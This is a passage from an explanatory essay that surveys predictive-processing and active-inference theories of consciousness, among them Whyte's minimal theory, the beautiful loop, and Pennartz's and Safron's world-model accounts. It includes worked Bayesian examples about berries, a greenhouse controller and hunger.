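The content of someone's experience can't change unless the posterior changes too, but the posterior can change without any difference in experience. For example, a brain could revise its estimate of blood pressure all day without the person noticing.

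This link is an additional assumption, though a natural one for anyone who already thinks that perception is inference. Whyte and colleagues think it follows, in some sense, from the formalism. That is hard to accept, because the equations guarantee that a creature described this way has a posterior but contain no term that refers to experience.

The commitment about choice separates conscious from unconscious inference. Whyte and colleagues offer it as the best explanation of why, in the models, the posteriors that best matched conscious content were the ones that drove choices, especially choices about what to report. It is also more careful than Friston's slogan. A woman looking at a cup sees a cup that is there now, and her inference about the future concerns what she might do with it. On the minimal theory, the content of experience can be an estimate of the present if that estimate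 is fit to guide what the person does next.

### Where sensing meets choosing

When a driver approaches a traffic light, the lower levels of her brain's model track continuous quantities, such as brightness and position. Higher levels represent categories, such as red or green, and distinct actions, such as braking or driving on. Between these levels, the model has to convert quantities into categories, and then convert the chosen action back into a continuous movement of her foot.

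Whyte and colleagues place the boundary of consciousness at this interface. The driver's pupils narrow in the glare without her comparing alternatives, so a continuous model is enough to control them. To decide whether to brake, she must compare the outcomes of braking and not braking. Reporting an experience is the same kind of choice, between saying "I saw it" and saying "I didn't".

A conscious posterior must last long enough to be distinct from momentary fluctuations in sensory input. The deepest levels of the model, however, change too slowly to match perceptual experience. The driver's belief that she is in Leeds guides many of her choices, but it does not change with every glance. The posterior must also be precise enough to distinguish the alternatives relevant to a decision. Judging whether a light is on, for example, requires less precision than judging its colour. Whyte and colleagues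 accept that the threshold for conscious access therefore varies with the task.

They also specify that a posterior need only be *able* to inform a choice. The driver sees that a parked van is blue, although she has nothing to decide about it. If people were conscious of a content only when they used it, they would not experience most of what they seem to see until they needed it.

Defining consciousness by a capacity has the awkward consequence that a person's consciousness can change while her brain activity stays the same. If a surgeon cuts the pathway by which the blue could have reached the driver's planning, at a moment when no signals are travelling along it, then according to the theory she stops being conscious of the blue. She does lose access to the information, since she can no longer use it, but it is much less obvious that her experience would change at that moment.

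The well-known patient D.F. shows that a person can lose the ability to choose a movement but keep the ability to guide it. *Visual experience in the predictive brain is univocal, but indeterminate* (Nave, 2021) describes her case. Brain damage left D.F. unaware of the size and shape of a slot in front of her, yet she easily posts a letter through it when asked. She can't show the slot's width with her hands or turn the letter to match the slot without posting it, and she doesn't start posting unprompted. Dave Ward, Tom Roberts and Andy Clark conclude that she can't combine what she sees with her knowledge and goals to grasp which actions are open to her.

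This is roughly what we would expect if the minimal theory were true, but the theory is not the only explanation. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner, the psychologists who studied D.F., proposed that separate brain pathways serve perception and the control of action, and their proposal does not involve expected free energy. In addition, the evidence that D.F. lacks visual experience of the slot comes from what she can say and deliberately do, so it bears most directly on access.

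### The predictive global workspace

The minimal theory draws heavily on global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed. On that theory, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and compete. A content becomes conscious when it wins the competition and spreads through a wide network that makes it available to memory, speech and planning.

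In 2021 Christopher Whyte and Ryan Smith rebuilt this idea as the predictive global workspace, an active inference model with two levels. The lower level infers what the stimulus is. The upper level has more temporal depth, meaning its states cover a longer stretch of time. Choosing a report requires this depth because describing a briefly flashed picture takes longer than the flash. In the model, conscious perception depends on precise posteriors passing up and down between the levels.

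Whyte and Smith simulated differences in attention and stimulus strength by varying the precision of the model's sensory evidence. As in real experiments, reports of seeing the stimulus did not rise in proportion to the evidence. The rise came with strong activity at the model's upper level and a signal resembling the P3b, a late brain wave that often accompanies reports of seeing something. The model also predicted that a correct expectation would shrink the P3b when people attended to a clearly visible stimulus, and an independent experiment by Schlossmacher and colleagues confirmed this.

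Other experiments seemed to count against the workspace theory, because activity in the prefrontal cortex and the P3b fell or disappeared when people no longer had to report what they saw. Whyte, Hohwy and Smith responded in *An active inference model of conscious access* by treating the effort of holding something in working memory as a mental action, which the simulated agent selects only when it has to report. When no report was required, the agent produced no P3b and less activity at the upper level. But its upper-level posterior stayed strong enough that it would have reported the stimulus nearly every time if asked.

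That result shows how a capacity to inform choice could persist when a person isn't using it. The model also predicted that signals from visual to prefrontal cortex would carry precise information about what a person sees even without a report, and Rowe and colleagues later found that they do. These are successes for the model, but they also fit a workspace theory without expected free energy. Whyte and colleagues have since used a similar two-level design to simulate responses to sound during sleep.

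### What would count against the theory

Nearly all active inference models treat attending to something as raising the precision of the evidence about it. Whyte and colleagues say that an effect of attention they could not model this way would be a very substantial blow to the theory. The theory would also lose plausibility if people reliably failed to trade reward against information as expected free energy requires when deciding where to attend, for instance in binocular rivalry. Whyte and colleagues summarize another prediction as "To See is to Look". In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues set out an experiment to test whether awareness depends on active inference.

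Most of these results would show whether active inference describes attention correctly, but it could describe attention correctly and still be wrong about which inferences people experience. Whyte and colleagues come closer to testing the claim about consciousness when they say it would be a bad sign if models of conscious and unconscious perception looked the same.

The most direct counterexample would be an unconscious posterior that is slow, precise and available to guide choice. An experience that could not guide any choice would be just as damaging but much harder to find, because experimenters learn what people experience from their choices, including what they choose to say.

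The core can also survive the failure of individual models. The model of Whyte, Hohwy and Smith links awareness of a stimulus to the range of things the stimulus could be. Recent evidence suggests that people may instead make a separate, more abstract judgement about whether anything is there. Whyte and colleagues concede that if this is right, the problem for their model might be insurmountable, but they would build another and keep the theory. This is reasonable in a young science, but it means that a successful model gives the core only limited support, since a failed one would have counted little against it.

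### The back of the tomato

To compare plans, a brain needs conditional predictions, like those that Hohwy and Seth connect with the felt presence of a cup. Seth's *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* (2014) developed this idea in response to the philosopher Alva Noë's question of how people looking at a tomato can be aware of the back they can't see. Noë and the psychologist Kevin O'Regan answered that perceivers have a practical mastery of how their sensations would change as they moved, but left open what this mastery amounts to in the brain.

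Seth answers that the brain's generative model predicts the results of a large repertoire of possible movements, most of which the person never makes. The richer this repertoire, the more the object seems to be really there. In his example, something flutters at the edge of view in a garden, and the brain guesses that it is a bird and selects the eye movement most likely to reduce its uncertainty. Friston and colleagues had used predictions about the results of such movements to explain where people look. Seth thinks the same kind of prediction makes an object seem present even to someone who keeps still.

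This would explain why René Magritte's painting of a pipe looks like a picture of a pipe rather than a real pipe. A viewer who walks around the canvas never sees the back of the pipe, so the brain has fewer predictions to make about it. Seth's main test case is synaesthesia, in which one experience regularly brings on another, as when a printed letter makes someone see a colour. The colour can be vivid, but synaesthetes do not usually take it to be part of the world. Seth suggests that the colour lacks presence because it does not come from an object whose behaviour the brain could have learned to predict.

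Synaesthetes are nonetheless conscious of these colours. So a rich set of predictions about movement can't be what makes a content conscious, and at most it explains one way conscious contents differ. The minimal theory can accommodate this case, because a synaesthete can use the colour to decide what to say about it.

Seth's account may also conflate seeing something as having volume with seeing it as present. A clear blue sky has no far side, yet it seems real. *Distinguishing volumetric content from perceptual presence within a predictive processing framework* separates the two, and Seth later accepted the philosopher Wanja Wiese's point that his account had been ambiguous between presence and objecthood. Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, doubts instead that mastery of how sensations change with movement is entirely in the head, and urges Seth to shift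 the emphasis from the brain to the world. If presence depends partly on the tomato itself, the brain's predictions can explain only part of it.

### Why doesn't perception seem probabilistic?

A posterior spreads probability over several possibilities, but people normally see one thing. If posteriors supply the content of experience, this difference needs explaining. Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, illustrates the problem with cells in the visual cortex that respond most strongly to vertical lines but also, more weakly, to lines tilted by up to 30 degrees either way. If their activity represents probabilities, it gives some probability to each of those tilts. Yet a vertical grid seen straight on in good light doesn't look tilted at all.

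One reply is that the brain pools the activity of many cells, which together pick out one orientation. Block accepts that an experimenter can do this with a scanner and a computer, but says he knows of no proposed mechanism for the perceiver's brain to do so. Another reply is that the probabilities are unconscious and experience reflects a sample drawn from them. Block objects that sampling models describe how people answer a question, whereas the sides of a computer screen look vertical even when nobody has asked about them. If each experience were a single random sample, illusions would also be common.

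Block prefers to explain perception by competition between groups of neurons. In one experiment on monkeys, researchers stimulated groups of cells that represented different directions of motion. When the directions were more than 140 degrees apart, one group suppressed the other completely, and when they were closer, the monkey perceived an average. Competition can therefore produce a single result without the brain representing probabilities. Block still accepts Bayesian mathematics as a description of what perception achieves. He compares perceivers to pea plants, which grow more roots in a pot with fluctuating nutrients than in one with steady nutrients when nutrients are scarce, and do the reverse when they are plentiful. A theory of risk predicts this behavior, even though the plants have no nervous system in which to represent risk.

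Some evidence supports the other side. Van Bergen and colleagues used brain scans to estimate the visual cortex's uncertainty about a grid's orientation. When uncertainty was high, people's judgements leaned more on their usual biases, which suggests that the brain keeps track of its own uncertainty. Block replies that it may instead be keeping track of how close the competition between representations was, and the experiment does not rule this out. He and another sceptic later wrote a paper with two defenders of probabilistic perception (Rahnev, Block and colleagues, 2021), which reports substantial disagreement over what the view means and how to test it.

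Clark (2018), in *Beyond the 'Bayesian blur' predictive processing and the nature of subjective experience*, accepts that experience seems definite and attributes this to perception being "the slave of action". He argues that creatures that must constantly act need a single view of the world to act on. As Nave explains, Hohwy had earlier suggested that the brain assumes only one object can be in a given place at a time. Clark thinks this isn't enough, because a brain could make that assumption and still keep two hypotheses open until better evidence came in. On his account, the need to act forces the brain to decide between them. Nave adds that it must be the need to *choose* an action, since patients like D.F. can guide a movement without the relevant experience.

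But an animal can choose one action without settling on one hypothesis. The animal in the worked example gave even odds that the berries on the sunlit bush were ripe, and it used those odds to calculate the score by which it chose where to go. Expected free energy is an average over hypotheses, so an animal that settled on one beforehand would discard information the calculation could use. Clark's argument therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that planning with several hypotheses at once takes a brain too long. That premise is plausible, but it concerns the limits of brains and does not follow from the need to act.

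The minimal theory can handle some of Block's cases more simply. Only fairly precise posteriors become conscious, so if the brain does pool its evidence about a vertical grid, there may be little spread left to experience. Ambiguous pictures are harder to explain, because people see one version at a time even though the evidence is evenly divided. Whyte and colleagues leave open whether experience depends only on the most probable state or also on how precise the posterior is. *Why Perceptual Experiences Cannot Be Probabilistic* argues that experiences do not meet the formal conditions for probability. If that is right, experience can't simply inherit the posterior's probabilities, and the theory must specify which feature of the posterior people experience.

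Nave also separates having a single view of the world from seeing it in full detail. Someone can see one definite crowd without seeing a definite number of faces. She suggests that people overestimate how much detail they see because the detail arrives whenever they need it, just as a refrigerator light is on whenever someone opens the door. Vagueness about details such as the number of faces comes from the coarser descriptions at higher levels of the brain's model, and a system that used no probabilities could have it too.

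### Experience or access?

Whyte and colleagues tie the difference between conscious and unconscious states to the mechanisms of conscious access. They arrived at their criterion by examining models of report, and even in the simulation without reports, they judged visibility by how often the agent would have reported the stimulus. This is promising as a theory of access because it explains why attention and stimulus strength both matter, and why the brain activity that accompanies seeing changes when people have to report.

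The minimal theory is also a theory of experience only if experience and access coincide in people. Block thinks experience can occur without access. He has argued that reverberating activity confined to the back of the brain can be conscious without triggering the wider activity of the workspace. The minimal theory can accommodate some of these cases, since a content only has to be able to inform a choice. But if the activity could not inform any choice, Whyte and colleagues would have to call it unconscious. Block might still count it as experience, and the person's reports could not settle the disagreement.

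Even if experience and access always go together in people, someone could still ask why being fit to guide a choice should feel like anything. Whyte and colleagues regard their condition as necessary and sufficient in humans, and in animals with similar brains, but remain agnostic about systems vastly different from us. That caution is sensible, but if a computer could meet the condition and feel nothing, then something else about humans must contribute to experience, and the theory does not identify it. Whyte and Smith's simulated agent already compares alternatives and selects reports based on a precise posterior. A programmer could add a continuous model of sensory input and run the agent on a laptop, where it would raise the same doubt as Rao and Ballard's network.

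Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, address this gap. They say the free energy principle is not a theory of consciousness, and that the computations it implies are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. They also distinguish being a conscious system from merely simulating one. Under the principle, describing a system's inferences is equivalent to describing how that physical system interacts with its surroundings. When a laptop simulates an agent, the agent's inferences describe an imaginary creature's dealings with an imaginary world, and we learn very little from them about how the laptop interacts with the room around it. If this distinction holds, a simulated planner need not feel anything, so planning is not enough for experience, which would also depend on what kind of physical system does the planning.

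## Experience as a simulated world that includes the one who simulates it

A person who looks up from a book finds herself in a room, with a window to one side and a clock ticking behind her. Several researchers hold that this whole scene is a world model running in her brain, and that having an experience consists of running the right kind of model. Dreams are the best evidence that a brain can produce such a scene largely by itself, since a dreamer can seem to walk through a house while lying still in the dark. *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming* describes the dreaming brain as running a virtual-reality model, and suggests that at some level consciousness is inference.

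That can't be the full answer, because brains also make inferences that nobody experiences. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* calls predictive processing incomplete as a theory of consciousness until it explains what separates conscious predictive mechanisms from unconscious ones. World-model theories offer different explanations of what separates them.

### A survey of the situation

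The neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz calls his theory neurorepresentationalism. *What is neurorepresentationalism?* (2022) defines conscious experience as a "multimodal, situational survey", meaning a best guess about the body and its surroundings that draws on several senses and covers the whole situation.

*Sensory Processing Across Conscious and Nonconscious Brain States* describes how the brain might build this survey from three levels of hypotheses. When a woman picks up a sheet of paper, each hypothesis at the lowest level concerns one feature within one sense, such as that something is white. At the intermediate level, the brain combines such features into a visual object. The highest level joins the senses, so that one hypothesis accounts for how the paper looks, feels and sounds. Pennartz calls the broadest of these hypotheses "superinferences" and proposes that they correspond to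 experiences.

Combining senses makes an estimate more accurate. At dusk, the animal in the berry example expected 20 millimetres, saw 26, and settled on 21.5 with a variance of 3. Suppose it also touches the berry, and touch gives a reading of 23 with a variance of 3. The precisions of the prior, sight and touch are 1/4, 1/12 and 1/3, which add up to 2/3. The new estimate is the average of the three values weighted by precision:

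(20/4 + 26/12 + 23/3) / (2/3) = 22.25

Combining the estimates halves the variance, to 1.5. This is a good reason for a brain to combine its senses, but it doesn't explain why the combined estimate should be felt when the separate ones are not.

Pennartz links the survey with experience because the two have the same features and the same use. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (Pennartz, Farisco and Evers, 2019) describes experience as rich in sensory qualities, unified, and placing the subject inside a situation. Experience also stays stable as the eyes move, and it is about things other than the brain activity behind it. An experience of exploding fireworks, for example, is produced by a brain in which nothing explodes. The survey is used for planning, which can't run without it, though reflexes and habits can. If the cheese a rat earns by pressing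 a lever loses its appeal, a rat that presses out of habit continues, while one that presses in order to get the cheese stops. Pennartz and colleagues treat such flexibility as one of six indicators of consciousness, which also include episodic memory and susceptibility to illusions, and they look for agreement among the indicators instead of relying on any one of them.

The shared features make the survey a good candidate for what people are conscious *of*, but they don't establish that running a survey is enough for consciousness. Pennartz grants that predictive processing leaves open why this kind of activity would give rise to experience, and he proposes that experience emerges from the levels of representation taken together. In familiar scientific cases of emergence, the lower level explains the higher one. For example, someone who knew enough about how water molecules attract and slide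 past one another could work out that water flows. Someone who knew the three levels of hypotheses could work out that the top one covers several senses, but couldn't work out from them that it feels like anything.

The theory doesn't require overt action, so it implies that a fully paralysed person can be conscious as long as her brain maintains the survey. In *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*, Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025) describe a collaboration to test the theory against two rivals.

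### Space, time, cause and a body

Adam Safron's integrated world modeling theory uses active inference to combine two other theories of consciousness, global workspace theory and integrated information theory. The latter, developed by Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to how much the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. In *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness*, Safron (2020) argues that both theories identify something necessary for consciousness but count too many things as conscious. Taken alone, integrated information theory could count a single elementary particle as minimally conscious, and workspace theory could count a computer program whose parts share a common message board.

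Safron adds that an integrated system or a workspace is conscious if and only if it can generate a world model that is coherent in space, time and causation. When someone pours tea, for example, her model has to locate the cup relative to the pot, represent the stream as moving, and represent the tilt of the pot as causing the flow. Safron argues that without these relations, nothing in the model could have a definite place or definite properties, so there would be no world to experience. He also argues that a coherent world model requires a self with a body and goals.

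The argument adapts Immanuel Kant, who held that people need concepts such as cause before they can make judgements about the world. Safron extends this requirement to experience. For the role of the self, the argument draws on Helmholtz, who thought that perceivers need a sense of their own agency to interpret their input. When the image of a room sweeps across the retina, for example, the brain has to work out whether the room moved or the head did.

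This argument makes it plausible that experiencing a *world* requires coherence, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that coherence is enough. Video game software tracks where things are, how they move and what happens when they collide, and it can give a character a body and goals. Safron partly accepts the implication that such software could be conscious. He thinks a conventional computer could "probably" be conscious if it had a physical body or a richly structured virtual one. Wiese and Friston's distinction between being a conscious system and simulating one counts against the virtual case, because the computer does not depend on the virtual body.

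In Safron's account, which creatures have experience also depends on whether basic experience requires coherence. In 2020 he associated basic experience with any working model of an embodied agent's sensory input, and coherence with higher forms of consciousness, though he added that basic experience might need coherence too. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (Safron, 2022) includes coherence in the definition of phenomenal consciousness. A creature that felt warmth or pressure but could not place them in any world would have experience under the 2020 version but not under the 2022 one. Safron leaves open how much coherence each kind of consciousness requires, and says the theory does "not quite" solve the hard problem.

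In Safron's example of pouring tea, small groups of neurons firing in fast rhythms estimate simple features, larger groups combine these into objects, and slower rhythms combine the objects into a scene. He locates the visual scene around the precuneus, a region near the midline at the back of the brain. Synchrony alone can't produce experience, since people lose awareness during absence seizures even though many of their neurons fire in synchrony. Safron can reply that neurons locked together in a seizure carry too little information to model a world. He also holds that people don't directly experience the hippocampus's maps of space, which would need more levels and closer ties to the senses to be experienced. So even on his theory, a brain can contain a detailed spatial model that nobody experiences.

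### A world model that contains itself

The beautiful loop theory (Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria, 2025) adds self-knowledge. It proposes three conditions under which active inference can model consciousness.

The first is a world model, which they call an epistemic field. It determines what the system can know or act on, and includes the person's body, surroundings, memories and sense of self. In *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, Laukkonen explains that the model is always running and comes mostly from the brain's own predictions, which it keeps correcting against sensory input.

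The second condition is a competition to enter the model. At any moment the brain has many possible interpretations of its input. Those that win are precise, fit the rest of the current model, and reduce uncertainty over the long term. Laukkonen and colleagues call this Bayesian binding. For example, a ventriloquist produces the sound, but his lips are still and the dummy's are moving. The hypothesis that the dummy is speaking fits the rest of the scene better, so the audience hears the voice coming from the dummy. A false inference can therefore win and become conscious.

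These two conditions resemble a global workspace with a world model inside it. The third, epistemic depth, is new. The system shares its current beliefs recurrently among all its levels, so the finished world model becomes part of the input for the next one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares this to people hearing their own voices as they speak. Because the system now models its own world model, that model contains the information that it exists. In the theory's terms, the system both generates the world model and knows it.

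Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish this from self-consciousness. Someone absorbed in a film may not be thinking about herself, but the film is still present to her. On their theory, the loop feeds back the entire scene, and her idea of herself is only one part of it. The knowing is spread through the system that produces the model, so no separate observer inside the brain has to look at it.

This is why they think the third condition completes the account. If a world model won every competition but never fed back into the system, there would be no one to experience it. The loop is supposed to provide a subject without adding a second mind to watch the model.

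### The hyper-model

Laukkonen and colleagues propose a hyper-model to put the loop into mathematical form. In ordinary predictive coding, each level can have its own estimate of how reliable its errors are. The hyper-model has hidden states that encode and control the weighting rules for all the levels, so it must track how the whole system is working.

In a simplified version of the berry example, the animal's prior has a variance of 4 and its readings in good light have a variance of 2, so the squared difference between expectation and reading should average 4 + 2 = 6. One evening it averages 16. If the berries are as varied as ever, the variance of the readings must have risen to 16 − 4 = 12. The animal should now move its estimate by 4/(4 + 12), or a quarter, of the error, instead of two thirds.

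The animal could make this correction for size alone, then discover separately that its estimates of colour and distance are also unreliable. With a hyper-model, it could instead infer a single cause, that its sight is currently poor, and reduce the weight of visual errors at every level while increasing the weight of touch. The new weights would change the estimates and errors, which would then provide evidence about whether the weights were right. The animal's model now includes an estimate of its own perception as well as of the berry.

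Laukkonen suspects that only a global parameter like this makes a mind flexible enough to cope when its entire picture of reality changes. He mentions psychedelics, which can radically change how people experience the world while leaving them aware of the change. But systems that estimate their own reliability aren't rare. Navigation software can infer from its recent errors that a satellite signal has become noisy, and rely more on its motion sensors. Laukkonen and colleagues could answer that the software adjusts a few weights and has no world model to feed back. That is a fair answer, but it means that the mathematics of precision control alone doesn't distinguish conscious systems from others.

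### Meditation and experience with almost no content

Laukkonen and Chandaria both meditate, and Laukkonen says the theory is based on their own experience as well as the science. They separate the loop from the contents of the model mainly because of reports of what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls minimal phenomenal experience, or pure awareness. Metzinger collected accounts from hundreds of people, mostly experienced meditators. They describe being awake and aware without concepts, a sense of time, or even a point of view. One wrote that it was "like seeing seeing, or awareness of being aware".

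On the beautiful loop theory, such a person has very little in her world model while the loop continues, so she has almost nothing to know except the knowing itself. *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (2025) develops a related idea. Its model gives an agent a second level that takes the first level's settings as input, so the agent can form beliefs about how it is forming beliefs. Meta-awareness, the explicit noticing of what is in one's mind, corresponds to the precision of these second-order observations. In an earlier simulation, agents with higher meta-awareness spent less time distracted without realising it. A third level can estimate the meta-awareness itself, which would correspond to being aware of being aware. The paper proposes that pure awareness arises when an agent models itself in this way and reaches very low free energy.

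The 2025 model is based on the assumption that an agent's beliefs correspond to experience, and its claims are meant as useful tools for exploring experience, not as a metaphysical theory. The model can explain why meditators describe awareness of awareness, but it can't be evidence that second-order beliefs create awareness, because the link between belief and experience is one of its assumptions.

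These reports are a problem for Safron because if someone can have an experience without time or perspective, then coherence in time and a bodily point of view are not necessary for experience. Safron could answer that a meditator's brain still models her body and surroundings, even if she doesn't notice it, or that the reports are inaccurate. Memory is a particular concern, since people describe the timeless state after it has ended, in words that come from their tradition. Laukkonen himself has shown experimentally that researchers can induce false insights that feel true. So a meditator's conviction that she has observed consciousness without content is evidence, but not decisive.

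Laukkonen offers better evidence from the loss of consciousness. Some advanced meditators can bring about a cessation, in which experience stops. He reports that activity in different brain regions becomes less correlated during cessations, and that general anaesthetics such as propofol have a similar effect. This suggests that consciousness needs widespread communication in the brain, as the loop theory predicts, but global workspace theory and integrated information theory predict it too. To favour the loop, an experiment would have to disrupt the return of the world model into the system while leaving the rest of the communication intact. Laukkonen hopes that brain stimulation will eventually make this possible, and accepts that the loop is the hardest of the three conditions to test.

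### An inner screen

Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues (2024), in *The inner screen model of consciousness*, reach a similar idea from the free energy principle. They use the term Markov blanket for a boundary, such as a cell membrane, through which all influence between a system and its surroundings passes. They describe the brain as a set of these boundaries nested inside one another, and propose that a conscious brain has an innermost one. Other parts of the brain write information onto it, as if onto a screen, and it influences them in turn through the chemical systems that adjust how strongly neurons respond.

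Nobody watches the screen, because the innermost system has no smaller system inside it to do so. Like the hyper-model, the innermost system influences how the rest of the brain weighs its signals, which is why Ramstead and colleagues connect consciousness with attention and action. The chain of readers ends where there is no further boundary, but the last reader could still process everything written on the screen without experiencing it. Ramstead and colleagues present their proposal as a step towards necessary conditions.

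### Is every model conscious?

The psychologist Susan Blackmore thinks the search for an extra ingredient is a mistake. In *What it's like to be a mental model* (1986), she proposed that all models of the world are conscious, and that consciousness belongs to these models rather than the people or brains that build them. Her 2025 conference abstract, *What is it like to be a predictive mental model*, restates the claim in terms of predictive processing. Nagel argued that humans could not find out what it is like to be a bat. Blackmore would ask instead what it is like to be a bat's model of the world, and she answers that it is like whatever the model describes.

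This gives her a simple account of why experiences differ. Being a brief model in early vision might be like a patch of edge, whereas being the model of a self in a room is like being someone in a room. In deep meditation, the connections that support the model of a self weaken, so the experience changes. In another 2025 abstract, *What is it like to be artificially intelligent?*, Blackmore applies the claim to machines, saying that a robot would not be conscious but its predictive models would be.

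Blackmore's claim is consistent. Anyone who explains experience by modelling but denies it to simple models has to say what those models lack, a question Blackmore does not face because she grants them experience. But her claim implies that Rao and Ballard's small network, which modelled bars and edges in photographs, had experiences in the 1990s. It also implies that a brain contains many separate experiences at any moment, most of which the person never knows about.

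A further problem is what determines which thing a model describes. The same equation can describe a weight bouncing on a spring and the current in a simple electrical circuit, so if a computer runs that equation, it is unclear whether being the model is like a moving weight or an oscillating current. Blackmore could say that a model describes whatever its predictions are connected to through the senses. That would answer the question for a bat, but it would make what it is like to be the model depend on something outside it. Even when it is clear what a model describes, she has to assume that a description of the world is like something from the inside. She says that her view leaves no explanatory gap, but it seems to adopt as a basic principle the very claim that needs explaining, that to model is to experience.

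### Information about oneself

All of these theories except Blackmore's rely to some degree on a self inside the model. Pennartz puts the subject's body in the scene, Safron adds a self that acts, and the loop feeds the whole scene back into itself. The hope is that once a model represents itself or its owner, there is someone for the world to appear to.

The beautiful loop contains the clearest version of the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

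1. A conscious person doesn't merely have a world model. She also knows that there is a world present to her.
2. A model that feeds back into itself contains the information that it exists.
3. So the system knows its world model.
4. A world model that a system knows in this way is an experience.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. "Know" can mean that a system contains accurate information and can use it, as a phone knows how much charge it has left. It can also mean that something is present to a subject, as a room is present to someone looking around it. Feeding a model back into itself gives the system knowledge in the first sense, but the fourth step is plausible only if the system has knowledge in the second sense, which the argument was supposed to explain.

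Higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the system has a thought about it, face a similar problem. As Chandaria and colleagues explain, critics ask whether that thought has to be conscious too. If it does, it needs another thought about it, and so on forever. If it doesn't, it is unclear how one unconscious state could make another conscious. The loop avoids the endless series because the model represents itself, so no further level is necessary. But if the world model was unconscious on its first pass through the system, we still need an explanation of why a second pass would make it conscious.

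Defenders of the loop can object that a phone stores one fact about itself in one place, whereas epistemic depth involves the entire world model and every level of the system. *Awareness of being* describes this depth as the degree to which a system recursively models its own capacity for knowing. This makes the loop more like a human mind, and it would explain why people can reflect on anything they experience and why they are so sure that they experience it. But a difference in scale explains a feeling only if there is a reason why more self-information should become felt, and the theory doesn't yet provide one.

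Someone could instead accept the fourth step as a fundamental fact, or as an identity that needs no further explanation, as water is H₂O. This position is coherent, but it would still need evidence that experience goes with epistemic depth more closely than with rival candidates, such as a multimodal survey or a coherent world.

### A sleeper and a greenhouse

Two cases show how the theories differ. One is a woman in dreamless sleep. Her brain still controls her breathing and can respond to a loud noise, and its connections still store what she knows about her house, but it isn't simulating a scene. The other is a greenhouse controller. It predicts the temperature from the heater setting, compares the prediction with a thermometer reading, and estimates how reliable the thermometer is. It also records how well its model has been predicting, and alerts the gardener when the model predicts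 badly.

Pennartz and colleagues class dreamless sleep, like anaesthesia and coma, as a state without awareness. The other conclusions below are inferences from what each theory requires.

| Theory | Dreamless sleeper | Greenhouse controller |
|---|---|---|
| Neurorepresentationalism | Not conscious: no survey of a situation | Not conscious: one sense and no situation |
| Integrated world modeling | Not conscious: no coherent world model running | Not conscious: almost no spatial model and no embodied self |
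| Beautiful loop | Depends on whether the loop continues | Not conscious: no world model to feed back |
| Inner screen | Depends on whether the innermost system still influences the rest | Unclear |
| Blackmore | The woman is not, but any models her brain is running are | The device is not, but its model is |

The beautiful loop theory can lead to a different conclusion about the sleeper than the first two theories. If dreamless sleep breaks up communication across the brain, all three imply that she has no experience. But if communication continued while the world model was nearly empty, Laukkonen and colleagues would have reason to attribute bare awareness to her, like that of the meditators, while Pennartz and Safron would not. Asking her in the morning might not settle the question, because she could say that she remembers nothing whether she had no experience or had one without content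 or memory.

The controller models its own reliability, and because it has only one level, a single precision setting already governs the whole system. Feeding its entire model back into its input would be easy. The controller fails to qualify because its model is too simple, so the first condition excludes it, even though the third, the loop, is supposed to explain awareness. In *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, Rorot (2021) reviewed theories in this family and concluded that they need at least precision and a sufficiently complex model. The controller has precision, but its model has very little complexity.

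The gardener could replace the controller with a robot that sees, hears and feels its way around the greenhouse, plans its work, and protects its own battery and joints. As its model became richer, the robot would come closer to meeting Pennartz's criteria and then Safron's. Laukkonen and colleagues would still ask whether it had a loop that fed the finished model back into the system, so that the robot could model that too. Laukkonen's view of flexibility suggests testing whether the loop makes a difference by moving the robot somewhere that breaks most of its assumptions, such as a boat in rough water, and seeing whether it can rebuild its whole picture of the world. If it recovered without the loop, the loop would no longer seem necessary for that kind of flexibility. If it recovered only with the loop, that would show what the loop is useful for, but not whether the robot felt anything.

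## Experience as the felt regulation of a living body

The theories in the previous section begin with a model of the world and add a self to it, but other researchers begin with the body. They think experience grows out of the brain's work of keeping the body alive, which it has to do before it can do anything else. Hunger, cold and pain feel bad from the start, whereas a complete and accurate survey of a room need not be pleasant or unpleasant. If experience begins with feelings like hunger, it is easier to see why things matter to the person who has it.

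### Hunger as a prediction error

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as heartbeat, temperature and hunger. Predictive processing treats it much like vision: the brain predicts the signals that should be arriving from the body and registers the difference. Suppose a woman sets out on a long walk with a blood-sugar level of 5 millimoles per litre. By early afternoon her body's signals indicate a level of 4, and signals of this quality have a variance of 0.25. If her brain treated 5 as an ordinary expectation, with a variance of 1, the rule from the berry example would give:

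estimate = 5 + [1 / (1 + 0.25)] × (4 − 5) = 4.2

Her brain would have inferred, more or less correctly, that her blood sugar was low, and most of the prediction error would have disappeared without her eating anything. An animal that handled every shortage this way would starve even though its model of its condition was accurate.

The expectation therefore has to work as a target. As Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, explains, active inference gives expectations about vital quantities such high precision that evidence can't revise them, so only action can remove the error. With a variance of 0.01 instead of 1:

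estimate = 5 + [0.01 / (0.01 + 0.25)] × (4 − 5) = 4.96

Now nearly all of the error remains. Her liver releases stored sugar, which raises her blood sugar to perhaps 4.5, but its stores are limited, so the rest of the error lasts until she eats a sandwich. On this account, hunger is roughly what the persisting error feels like, and it fades as the error does.

The numbers are invented, and real hunger also depends on hormones, the stomach and habit. The example uses one number as both a belief and a goal. A brain that believed its sugar was 4.96 when it was 4 would be wrong, so fuller models separate the estimate of the body's state from the preferred state.

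The woman could also have eaten before her blood sugar fell. If climbing lowers it by 0.4 an hour, a three-hour climb will take it from 5 to 3.8. Physiologists call this anticipatory regulation allostasis.

### The beast machine

René Descartes argued that animals were machines without the rational mind that sets people apart. Seth borrows the old name for such creatures, "beast machines", but argues that people have the experiences they do because they are living, self-maintaining animals.

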